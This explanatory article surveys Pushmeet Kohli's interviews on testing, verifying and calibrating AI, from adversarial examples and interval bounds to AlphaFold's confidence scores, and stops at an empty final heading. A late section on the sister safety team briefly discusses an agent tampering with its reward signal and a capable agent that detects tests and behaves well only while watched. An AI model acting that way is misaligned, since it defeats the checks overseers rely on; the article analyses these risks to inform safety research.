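# Pushmeet Kohli's interviews and talks on reliable and responsible AI

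## Who Pushmeet Kohli is and where he has spoken

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory. He joined in 2017, when it was still called DeepMind, set up a team to make machine learning systems safe and reliable, and soon also took charge of the laboratory's science programme. That programme produced AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and later AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for new algorithms. Since 2019 he has explained in lectures, podcasts and interviews when people should trust such systems. His answers draw a good deal on the field he started in, where researchers prove that software is correct.

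### From formal methods to DeepMind

Kohli grew up in Dehradun, according to TIME's 2023 profile, and took his first degree, in computer science, in India. A good teacher of automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines, drew him to formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a program will and will not do. He told the rest of the story to Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Microsoft had started a research laboratory in India and was asking computer science departments there to nominate students for internships. Kohli's department nominated him without telling him. He found out when a researcher in Redmond emailed to ask for a call seven or eight hours later, at one or two in the morning in India. He got the internship, in what he considers one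 of the best formal methods groups in the world. He had planned to finish his degree and stay near his family, but a Microsoft researcher who was leaving for a university offered him a doctoral position he had not applied for.

The doctorate was on optimisation for computer vision, and its title was *Minimizing Dynamic and Higher Order Energy Functions using Graph Cuts*. Suppose that a program has to mark each pixel of a photograph as "person" or "background". One can give every possible marking x a score, its energy:

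E(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum adds a penalty wherever a pixel's label xᵢ fits its colour badly, and the second adds one wherever two neighbouring pixels i and j have different labels. The best marking has the lowest energy. A picture of n pixels has 2ⁿ markings, which is far too many to try, so a graph cut instead treats the pixels as nodes in a network and finds the way to split the network in two with the smallest total penalty. For a large class of energies, this provably gives the minimum. "Higher order" energies add terms for bigger groups of pixels, and "dynamic" ones change a little from one video frame to the next, so the program can reuse earlier work. The thesis won the Sullivan Doctoral Thesis Award, which Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* still lists.

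Someone with this training will naturally think that mathematics might settle whether a neural network is reliable. Formal methods aim to prove that a program works on every run, whereas a few hundred trial runs show only that it usually works. Similarly, a graph cut finds the best of a huge number of possible markings without checking each one. When Wiblin asked which research outside safety would help safety most, Kohli named optimisation.

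After a postdoctoral post at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, Kohli joined Microsoft Research, where he spent nearly eleven years, according to TIME. He worked first on computer graphics, then on Kinect, the camera that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Kinect had to estimate a player's pose from images, and Kohli dates his serious interest in large learned models to that project. He went on to work on probabilistic programming, game theory and information retrieval, and ended as director of research in the Cognition group, which wanted to build systems that could do nearly every type of task people do. He told Wiblin and Harris that this applied work made his later move into deep learning easy because he already knew the problems involved. He said that data sets are always biased and that practitioners resort to hacks to make a model work on new cases, and he wanted to know whether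 anyone could give those hacks a formal basis.

### Two teams at once

By mid-2019 Kohli was leading both safety and science work at DeepMind, rather than moving from one to the other. In the June 2019 interview he described robustness and safety as the focus of his "initial work" and said that he had "more recently" taken charge of the science programme too. A notice for a London School of Economics lecture two weeks earlier, *Towards robust and explainable artificial intelligence* (Kohli, 2019), already described him as leading both groups. In 2023 TIME reported that he still led both and would not choose a favourite, though his eyes lit up when he discussed the science.

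The safety team has had several names. TIME gives the original as Safe and Reliable AI. The LSE notice uses both "Robust Machine Learning" and "Secure Machine Learning", and Kohli spoke that summer of the "safe and robust AI team" and the "machine learning safety team". By 2023 it was Responsible and Reliable AI. The labels varied even within a single page, so the differences may not mean much, and the remit seems to have changed less than the name. In 2019 Kohli said his group dealt with the systems of the day, while a sister team at DeepMind, technical AGI safety, studied the problems that much more powerful systems would bring. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do more or less any intellectual task. Four years later he made the same distinction to TIME, saying his team handled the safety issues that come with deploying machine learning models "in the near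 term". His statements about reliability are therefore mostly about existing products and research tools, and it would be a mistake to take them as DeepMind's position on superhuman AI.

The science team grew into the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives unit, with projects in biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Kohli told Lubroth (2026), in *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*, how the unit picks its problems. Researchers in the field must agree that a solution would be transformative and will come eventually, but not within five to ten years. DeepMind must believe that they are wrong about the timing and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time. About two problems a year have met these criteria. Kohli gave a similar rule in 2019, when he excluded anything a doctoral student could solve with off-the-shelf methods.

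Google's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a staff page from June 2026, lists him as chief scientist of Google Cloud, the company's business in rented computing, and as a vice president at Google DeepMind. Neither that page nor Google Research's biography mentions a responsible or reliable AI team, but such biographies are short, and the omission does not prove that he gave up the work. Some of it now sits inside the science unit. SXSW London's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a festival speaker page, credits the unit with SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated content intended "to enable safe AI deployments".

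The management above him changed in August 2026. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Hassabis's new role includes the scientific uses of AI, which is Kohli's area. Kohli's own titles appear not to have changed.

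### The public record

His lectures are the most technical of his appearances and the worst documented. The abstract for his LSE talk presents adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) as a serious obstacle to using neural networks where safety matters. Kohli (2021) gave *Towards Safe, Reliable and Trustworthy AI* at a workshop of the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre in Cambridge. The listing gives his employer as Microsoft, which he had left four years earlier. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published an undated video of Kohli with the same title, so it may be the same lecture.

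Most of his other appearances are conversations, many of them on his employer's own programmes. He appeared in "AI for science", the sixth episode of the second season of DeepMind's podcast, presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry. The episode notes introduce him as head of science. He returned for Google DeepMind's *AI* (2024), and again in March 2026 for an episode on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, listed on moon.fm. Google's *Listen to a discussion on how AI can power scientific breakthroughs* (2025) features him as the guest on a different Google podcast.

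Investors have also hosted Kohli. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *The Transformative Power of AI in Science with Pushmeet Kohli* (Kohli, Pande and colleagues, 2024). The investor Sarah Guo interviewed him for No Priors' *Meet AlphaEvolve* (2025). Two partners at Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, interviewed him for *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, an episode that Metacast (2025) dates to 11 July. Lubroth's interview appeared in Decoding Bio, a newsletter about science and technology. The latest statement in the table is a comment to the Financial Times in mid-2026, which The Decoder also reported in *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

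| Date | Occasion | Host | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | Lecture | London School of Economics | Robust and explainable AI | Abstract |
| 3 June 2019 | 80,000 Hours Podcast | Robert Wiblin | Testing and verifying neural networks; careers | Full transcript |
| 13 December 2021 | Lecture | Isaac Newton Institute | Safe, reliable and trustworthy AI | Listing |
| Undated | Lecture | Alan Turing Institute | Safe, reliable and trustworthy AI | Video |
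| February 2022 | DeepMind: The Podcast | Hannah Fry | AI for science | Audio |
| September 2023 | Magazine profile | TIME | His two teams | Reporter's article |
| November 2023 | What's Your Problem? | Jacob Goldstein | His work at DeepMind | Audio |
| 18 June 2024 | a16z Podcast | Steph Smith | AI in science, with Vijay Pande | Audio |
| 9 October 2024 | Google DeepMind: The Podcast | Hannah Fry | Proteins, materials, weather, mathematics | Audio |
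| 26 June 2025 | No Priors | Sarah Guo | AlphaEvolve, with Matej Balog | Audio |
| 11 July 2025 | Training Data | Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital | AlphaEvolve and automatic checks | Full transcript |
| 15 September 2025 | Google AI: Release Notes | Logan Kilpatrick | Choosing problems; AlphaEvolve; AI Co-Scientist | Audio |
| 10 March 2026 | Google DeepMind: The Podcast | Hannah Fry | Ten years of AlphaGo, with Thore Graepel | Audio |
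| 1 May 2026 | Decoding Bio | Pablo Lubroth | Choosing problems; validation | Edited transcript |
| Mid-2026 | Comment to the press | Financial Times | DeepMind's change of strategy | Quotation in an article |

Kohli also gives his view of AI in science in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus* (Kohli, 2026).

An executive has little reason to dwell on failures when talking to a friendly host, who in turn has little reason to press. Wiblin told his listeners that he worried about advanced AI, but the episode also advertised jobs at DeepMind, with an addendum on its vacancies. When he asked how confident Kohli was in his team's methods, Kohli gave no estimate. He replied that a problem with an obvious answer would not be a good one for DeepMind, then talked about the laboratory's place between academic and applied research. Lubroth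 raised an awkward finding from a paper in *Nature* that AI helps individual scientists publish more, while the range of topics that science as a whole covers shrinks by 5%. Kohli called this "a classic correlation versus causation phenomenon" and predicted that every field would benefit in time, and the conversation moved on.

The break-up of the AlphaFold team shows how much an interview can leave out. In May 2026 Kohli described the unit's method of choosing grand challenges to Lubroth in the present tense, and mentioned general-purpose agents as a more recent interest. Within months the press reported that DeepMind had dispersed AlphaFold's researchers, and Kohli told the Financial Times, "The strategy has evolved." But a DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves were more than a year old, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists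 aren't alarmed*. If so, they happened before the interview with Lubroth, which did not cover them.

Even a full transcript can contain errors. In Sequoia's, a program finds hidden "cemeteries" in a mathematical problem, where Kohli must have said "symmetries." Kohli also places the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg at New York University, but Ellenberg works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Such slips barely affect an account of what Kohli thinks, but names and numbers he gives from memory are better taken from the published research.

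Kohli's interviews are good evidence of what he was willing to say in public on a given date and of the arguments he used. They span seven years, so readers can compare his early answers with later ones. His admissions deserve more weight than his enthusiasm. For example, he told Sequoia's hosts that researchers were still studying why several copies of a language model working together produce better ideas than one. Establishing whether a method works requires experiments, preferably run by other people.

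### Five terms and a postcode reader

Imagine a machine in a sorting office that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter down the right chute.

A **specification** is a statement of what a system should do, which people can use to check its behaviour. For the postcode reader, it might be to output the digit people see whenever they agree on what it is. No engineer can program this rule directly, so engineers train the machine on thousands of digits labelled with the right answers. Kohli calls such a set of examples a partial specification because it gives the right answer only for those digits.

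**Generalisation** is a system's correct behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data. For example, a machine that reads handwriting generalises if it can read the handwriting of someone whose writing was not among the training examples.

**Robustness** is correct behaviour when inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an opponent. For a machine that reads handwritten digits on mail, rain might smudge the ink, or a prankster who has studied the machine might add three faint dots to a 4 so that the machine reads it as a 9, while every postal worker still sees a 4. The prankster's altered digit is an adversarial example.

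**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For example, if x is an image of a 4 and f is the function that the machine computes, engineers might prove that f(x′) = 4 for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x by at most a small amount ε. The proof covers every image in that set, which is far more than anyone could test one at a time.

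**Validation** means checking a result against the real world, here by following a thousand letters and counting how many reach the right house.

A machine can pass one of the last two checks and fail the other. The proof about the 4 holds without exception, but only inside its set. It would miss an error on a 7 with a bar through the stem if nobody thought to put barred sevens into the specification, and it would miss a chute that empties into the wrong sack. Following the letters would expose both faults, but a thousand safe deliveries don't guarantee that the next will be safe. Kohli's 2019 lectures and interviews are largely about proof and the deliberate search for failures. By 2025 he was telling Sequoia's hosts that a result needs real-world validation unless one completely trusts the computation that scored it.

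## 2017 to 2021: testing and proving that neural networks behave

Kohli's early argument begins with a change in how people make software. Programmers used to spell out how a computer should do a task, but in machine learning they supply examples of what they want, and an optimisation procedure finds some way of producing it. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that these examples only partly specify the task. A program that has memorised ten answers fits ten correct pairs of input and output as well as one that has learned the task. Researchers had studied generalisation since the beginning of machine learning, he said, but mostly in simple models, and the networks of 2019 could fail in far more ways.

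He set out some remedies that March in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post written with three members of his group. DeepMind first published it as *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) count any behaviour that departs from a system's specification as a bug.

His lectures covered the same subject. The abstracts of *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and his LSE talk are nearly identical, and in both he wanted researchers in formal methods and machine learning to work together. His Newton Institute and Turing Institute talks are almost certainly the same lecture, because the Alan Turing Institute's conference *Interpretability, safety, and security in AI* (2021) was part of the Newton Institute's programme on the mathematics of deep learning. In the 47-minute recording, Kohli discusses "spec-consistent machine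 learning", which means training a model to meet stated requirements as well as to fit its data.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Engineers usually test a network on data held back from training, which measures its average performance on cases much like those it was trained on. Kohli complained that people then claim to have solved image recognition when they have solved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He asked what would count as solving image recognition itself, but said only that the question needed a lot more work.

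Kohli compared testing to interviewing a person. A few questions reveal a lot because the interviewer is also human and can guess how the candidate would answer others. Such guesses would be less accurate for a bird, and they can be badly wrong for a neural network. A network may do very well on photographs that human experts struggle to label, yet label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. In the DeepMind post's example, a network labels an image a sloth and a slightly altered copy a race car, with more than 99% confidence both times. No pixel differs by more than 0.0078, which is about two of the 255 steps between black and white if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

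Random testing can also miss rare failures, even if networks make the same kinds of mistakes as people. If a system fails on one input in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Searching for failures

Kohli's group therefore chose its tests adaptively, as in some computerised exams, where each question depends on the previous answer. Even when a car drives safely from A to B, a tester learns something about how it takes corners and can choose the next route accordingly.

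The group tried this on agents that had learned by trial and error to collect a reward. One method varied the agent's surroundings to make its expected reward as low as possible. Another trained a second model on the agent's past experience to predict which situations would make it fail, and concentrated the tests on those. Kohli and colleagues report that these methods found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or been missed altogether. In one experiment, the agents navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average, and almost never failed in random mazes. The search found mazes in which they nearly always failed, even after the researchers removed many of the walls. These were ordinary, easy mazes, and nobody had tampered with the agents' vision, so the failures support Kohli's warning that a bug will show up naturally if an adversary doesn't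 find it first.

A search that finds nothing proves little, however, because it may have been a poor search. Many image classifiers that had looked robust scored close to 0% once researchers attacked them with stronger methods. Chongli Qin, a member of Kohli's group, explained one cause in a lecture. The usual defence is adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in B of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

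Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and B for the set of permitted disturbances. The inner part finds the disturbance δ that makes the error L largest, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce that error. The inner search takes a lot of computation, so engineers cut it short. *Responsible Innovation & Artificial Intelligence*, by Qin and Gabriel, shows that training can then produce a network whose error varies so jaggedly from one input to the next that a short search misses harmful disturbances a better search could find.

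### An infinite number of questions

Kohli's alternative was to ask a network an "infinite number of questions" at once. There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, has 784 pixels, and if each could take only three values, there would be more than 10³⁷⁰ possible images. Kohli pointed out that a room contains infinitely many points, yet six equations, for the walls, floor and ceiling, enclose them all. Researchers can enclose a set of inputs in the same way, then calculate a shape that must contain every output those inputs can produce. Software researchers call this abstract interpretation.

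Intervals give the simplest version. Take a toy network with two inputs, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. ReLU is a common operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.3

and its answer is right whenever the margin is positive. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. The sum gives h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin therefore cannot fall below 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and a few subtractions have certified the answer for every one of the infinitely many inputs.

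The true minimum is higher, at 0.3. The calculation paired the lowest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ cannot be both. This usually does no harm, but if the 0.3 in the margin were 0.5, the bound would drop to −0.1 while the true minimum would be 0.1. The network would still be right everywhere, but the method couldn't prove it. Verification researchers call such a method sound because it never certifies a false property, and incomplete because it may fail to certify a true one.

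There are two ways to repair the proof. The first is to cut the range of x₁ into four equal pieces and treat each separately, which gives a bound of 0.05 on every piece. The second is to keep track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs. In this region x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, x₁ cancels, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The DeepMind group's verifier was closer to the second approach. It treated verification as a search for the largest violation of the specification, and used duality, a technique from optimisation, to compute an upper limit on that violation without finding the violation itself. If the limit rules out any violation, the proof is complete.

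Crude intervals are also useful in training. They take little computation, so engineers can include the bound in training and steer the network towards parameters for which even a loose bound is good enough. The group found that this lowered the provable error rate (the most errors that any adversary could cause) below the best earlier results on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Many researchers had doubted that the method would work.

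Kohli was hopeful partly because neural networks repeat a few simple operations, whereas ordinary programs mix many kinds. He also thought engineers could sometimes infer a property from a network's design. His example was a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, so its output should not depend on where an object is. This holds only partly, because many such networks discard some positions between layers, and a shift of one pixel can change the output.

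### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Size was the main technical obstacle. Four pieces were enough in the toy example, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and even cutting each range in half would make 2³⁰⁷² pieces. In the abstract of a 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Kohli's co-author Krishnamurthy Dvijotham still described methods that were both tight and scalable as a challenge, though he also had proofs about networks that had not been possible before.

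Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets, and still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two repairs from the toy example. It tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs, and when that isn't enough, it splits the problem into cases.

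| Task in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Images, with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Images, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network can be in the table even if no tool can prove everything asked about it. The organisers set only 18 problems on VGGNet16, with an average of 20 minutes for each. Language models are far larger than VGGNet16. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over a thousand times as many, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. Language models are also transformers, and Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as the networks in the competition's vision transformer set. Some bigger entries include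 transformer layers, but only five of their inputs vary.

Proofs need checking as well. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the competition organisers seldom know the correct answer in advance, so a false proof may be discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verifier's result can differ from the computed one when a margin is close to zero.

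The 2019 post expressed hope that AI would help build verifiers, and that has started to happen. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months.

### Verifying only what people can specify

When Wiblin asked whether formal verification would ever cover the systems people want to use, Kohli said the more pertinent question was whether anyone could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify". He was less worried about the proofs, which he regarded as a hard search problem of a kind that computer scientists had solved before.

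Rohin Shah gives an example of an incomplete specification in a discussion under the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*. A student asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies that each item in the output must be smaller than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so a verifier would pass it. The student forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

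Sorting has a correct specification, which a more careful student would find. Kohli's own example, a car, is harder to specify. Suppose he tells a listener that a car has four wheels and can drive itself, and the listener then mistakes a child's four-wheeled scooter for a car. Kohli can add that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it, but this only helps because he and the listener already share such concepts. Nobody knew whether a machine shared them. Engineers can compare what a network computes with a concept written as an equation, but they have no equation for a car.

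His group was able to go somewhat beyond small disturbances to images. Qin and Gabriel list specifications such as obeying the laws of physics, ignoring the colour of a handwritten digit, protecting sensitive data and becoming less certain on unfamiliar inputs. These requirements are useful, but a system could meet all of them and still do its job badly. One research direction in the DeepMind post is learning specifications from human feedback. Researchers at UC Berkeley, who have worked on verified AI since 2016, also count formal specification among five main challenges.

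It is very hard to specify formally how a language model should behave. For an image classifier, "do not change the answer when a pixel changes by less than ε" is a limited rule but easy to write down. Text has no equivalent of a slightly dimmer pixel, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and nobody has a formula for "give honest and useful advice". Even a verifier fast enough for a trillion parameters would still need a formal specification to check the model against.

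### Safety as a seatbelt

Wiblin described a view in which some researchers make AI more powerful while others fix the problems that result. Kohli replied that many people think of safety work as a tax, but he did not. He compared it to wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world. The belt will hardly ever matter over a single kilometre, but a driver who wears one is more likely to finish the journey than a driver who doesn't.

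As an invented example, if the risk of an accident is 1 in 100,000 per kilometre, a one-kilometre trip is almost perfectly safe, but the chance of at least one accident over 40,000 kilometres is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. A seat belt doesn't prevent these accidents, but it gives the driver a better chance of surviving one and carrying on. Risk accumulates in the same way for a system that makes millions of decisions, even if each decision is very safe.

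The episode is better known for another comparison, that nobody builds a bridge and then calls in separate engineers to stop it falling down. In the transcript, Wiblin makes the comparison and Kohli agrees with it, though the episode's introduction attributes the view to Kohli.

Kohli's seatbelt comparison understates the drawbacks of safety measures in AI, because a seatbelt has almost none. *Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a talk given the day after his April 2020 lecture, described how robust training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and presented a method that reduces this loss by using unlabelled data. Kohli's driver also bears all the risk, whereas a company that releases a product early may collect the profit while other people suffer the harm. Safety can then be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

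Wiblin asked whether it might be better to delay some capabilities research until safety work caught up. Kohli called the answer "very contextual". He said that people who deploy a system where lives are at stake ought to understand its behaviour, while those trying out a proof of concept don't need to. Later he gave the example of automatic transcription, which was already fast and quite accurate, but which nobody should rely on at the United Nations if a wrong word could start a war. This is sensible advice about deployment, but it doesn't answer Wiblin's question about which research should come first.

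### The sister team

Kohli's team shared techniques with its sister team, technical AGI safety. He thought the two teams faced quite similar underlying problems, which one discussed as value alignment and the other as consistency with a specification. Asked whether the two kinds of work would merge as systems grew more powerful, he said "one would hope so". In 2023 he still set his near-term work apart, telling TIME that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been working on safety "from day zero".

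He did grant one large difference between an AGI and a system with a single job. The single-job system needs only a limited specification language, but an AGI could in principle take on any problem, and no existing formal language covers everything people might want to ask of it. An AGI might also have concepts of its own, in which case people would have to build a translator or make sure during development that its concepts stayed close to human ones.

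Shah thought the difference went deeper. He liked the analogy with software, but noted that engineers can probably write down the safety rules for a traffic light, whereas nobody can do so for a very powerful AI system whose mistakes could be just as serious or worse. Elsewhere in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he worried much less about an AI system causing an irreversible catastrophe by accident than about one working against people and causing one intentionally. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that most such intentions can also be seen as ignorance. For instance, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal does not know that the signal no longer matches what its designers wanted. On her account, Kohli's framework still applies, because the fault is again a gap between the stated and intended specifications.

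A system that can recognise a test is a harder case for Kohli's methods. An image classifier gives the same output for the same picture in the laboratory and on the road, so it will fail on the same pictures in both. But a capable agent may detect signs that it is in a simulation and behave well while it sees them. Adaptive testing would then find few failures, however the test cases were chosen, because every test case would contain those signs. A proof over all inputs would not have this weakness, since it would also cover inputs without the signs.

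## 2018 to 2024: AlphaFold, stated confidence and watermarks

AlphaFold became Kohli's main example of an AI system that earned people's trust, even though nobody has proved that it is correct. It did well in a contest whose answers its makers could not have seen, and it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so users know which parts to doubt.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take years and, according to Kohli's *Daedalus* essay, hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

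### A test with hidden answers

The contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have just determined a protein's structure hold back the result. Entrants receive only the amino acid sequence, and assessors compare the predicted shapes with the real ones. In *How AI Solved a Biological Mystery* (What's Your Problem, 2023), Kohli told Jacob Goldstein that scientists can easily fool themselves about progress. CASP makes it harder for them to do so because teams cannot tune their models to structures they have not seen.

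Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as it will fit, then calculate a score out of 100:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. Goldstein asked whether a score of about 60 meant that a prediction was half right. It doesn't quite, because a prediction can score 60 with 20% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 45% within 2, 75% within 4 and all of them within 8. The protein's outline would be roughly right, but a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in it would need far more precision.

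| | Kohli's figures, 2023 | Median, hardest proteins | AlphaFold, all proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entries before AlphaFold | 25 to 40 | Roughly 30 to 40 | – |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | Above 60 | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Past 85 to 90, the level for usefulness | 87.0 | 92.4 |

Kohli remembered the scores well, but his account overstates DeepMind's first win. The next two teams in 2018 also used deep learning and scored 52.5 and 52.4 on the hardest proteins, so much of the rise from 40 reflected progress across the field. In 2020, DeepMind was far ahead of every other team.

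The 2018 version used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids, and a conventional program to find a shape that fitted those distances. Although this design had won, the team abandoned it and built a network that predicted the shape directly from the sequence. Kohli recalled that the new model scored around 20 at first and sometimes stalled at 45 or 50. Like its rivals, it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 150,000 structures.

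AlphaFold's 2020 score was so high that some organisers suspected cheating. One protein helped to settle the matter, because the laboratory that submitted it had not worked out the structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Its scientists had X-ray measurements, but these lose part of the information needed to reconstruct a shape. A good enough guess can supply what is missing, and AlphaFold's prediction fitted the data. The biologist Andrei Lupas told *Nature* that his group had spent a decade on the problem.

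But a CASP score is an average, and Kohli had complained in 2019 that people read too much into averages. It also covers only proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. A biologist studying an unusual protein needs to know whether the prediction for that protein is right.

### Which predictions to doubt

In 2025, Kohli told Sequoia Capital's hosts that he thought people used AlphaFold because it also indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Even if it were right 99% of the time, he said, an unlucky user might spend a year or two on a wrong prediction and then tell everyone not to use it. He guessed that the real figure was 90% or 95%.

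AlphaFold's main confidence score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It estimates how closely the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours match the real ones. During training, part of the network learns to predict this accuracy by comparing AlphaFold's predicted structures with known ones. DeepMind labels scores above 90 very high, 70 to 90 confident, 50 to 70 low, and anything below 50 very low.

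Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 predictions are wrong, but only 16 of the 800 it marks as confident are wrong. Using only the confident predictions would lower the error rate from 10% to 2%.

| | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked confident | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Marked doubtful | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A biologist who relies only on the confident predictions cuts the risk of a wasted project from one in ten to one in fifty, but passes over 116 correct predictions. The labels would be useful even if the system gave the confident predictions a 99.9% chance of being correct. A calibrated system would give them 98% and the others 58%.

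On average, AlphaFold's predicted accuracy is close to its actual accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) compared the two for 10,795 protein chains and found that they rose almost one for one, though they did not match for every chain and the correlation was 0.76. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold on human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had confidence scores above 70 out of 100, which qualifies Kohli's statement to Sequoia's hosts that AlphaFold 2 could find the structure of all proteins. Many of the remaining amino acids are in stretches with no fixed shape, for which a low score is correct.

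In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's confident predictions with 102 maps made from X-ray data. They prepared the maps without using the published structures, to avoid biasing the comparison. Many predictions matched remarkably well. But their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, against 0.86 for the structures that laboratories had deposited, and some parts with pLDDT scores above 90 were wrong. In some proteins, each section had the right shape but was at the wrong angle to the next. pLDDT misses this kind of error because it estimates only local accuracy, so users also have to check AlphaFold's separate estimate of it.

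The study supports Kohli's claim that the scores help people decide what to trust, but it doesn't justify skipping the experiment when details matter, as they do in drug design. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's shape without the drug molecules or other chemicals that may change it.

### Language models

Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that the language models of 2025 lacked calibrated uncertainty. This was broadly true of the chatbots people used, though not of every language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that before GPT-4's final training, the probabilities it gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The final training, which made it a better assistant, weakened the match.

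In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading models difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence. The models were usually wrong and usually confident, with calibration errors above 70%. However, the organisers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, which makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put part of the blame on grading, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Developers who train and compare models this way therefore encourage guessing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a model also had to state a confidence q, and lost points according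 to how far q was from the outcome. If its real chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so it pays to state the true chance. The models became much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kohli was therefore criticizing a fault that developers could reduce. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so the results don't establish how well the models of late 2026 are calibrated. AlphaFold also had an easier task, because its confidence score predicts a single measurable error, while a chatbot's answer may be partly true, misleading or a matter of opinion.

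### Releasing an "untested model"

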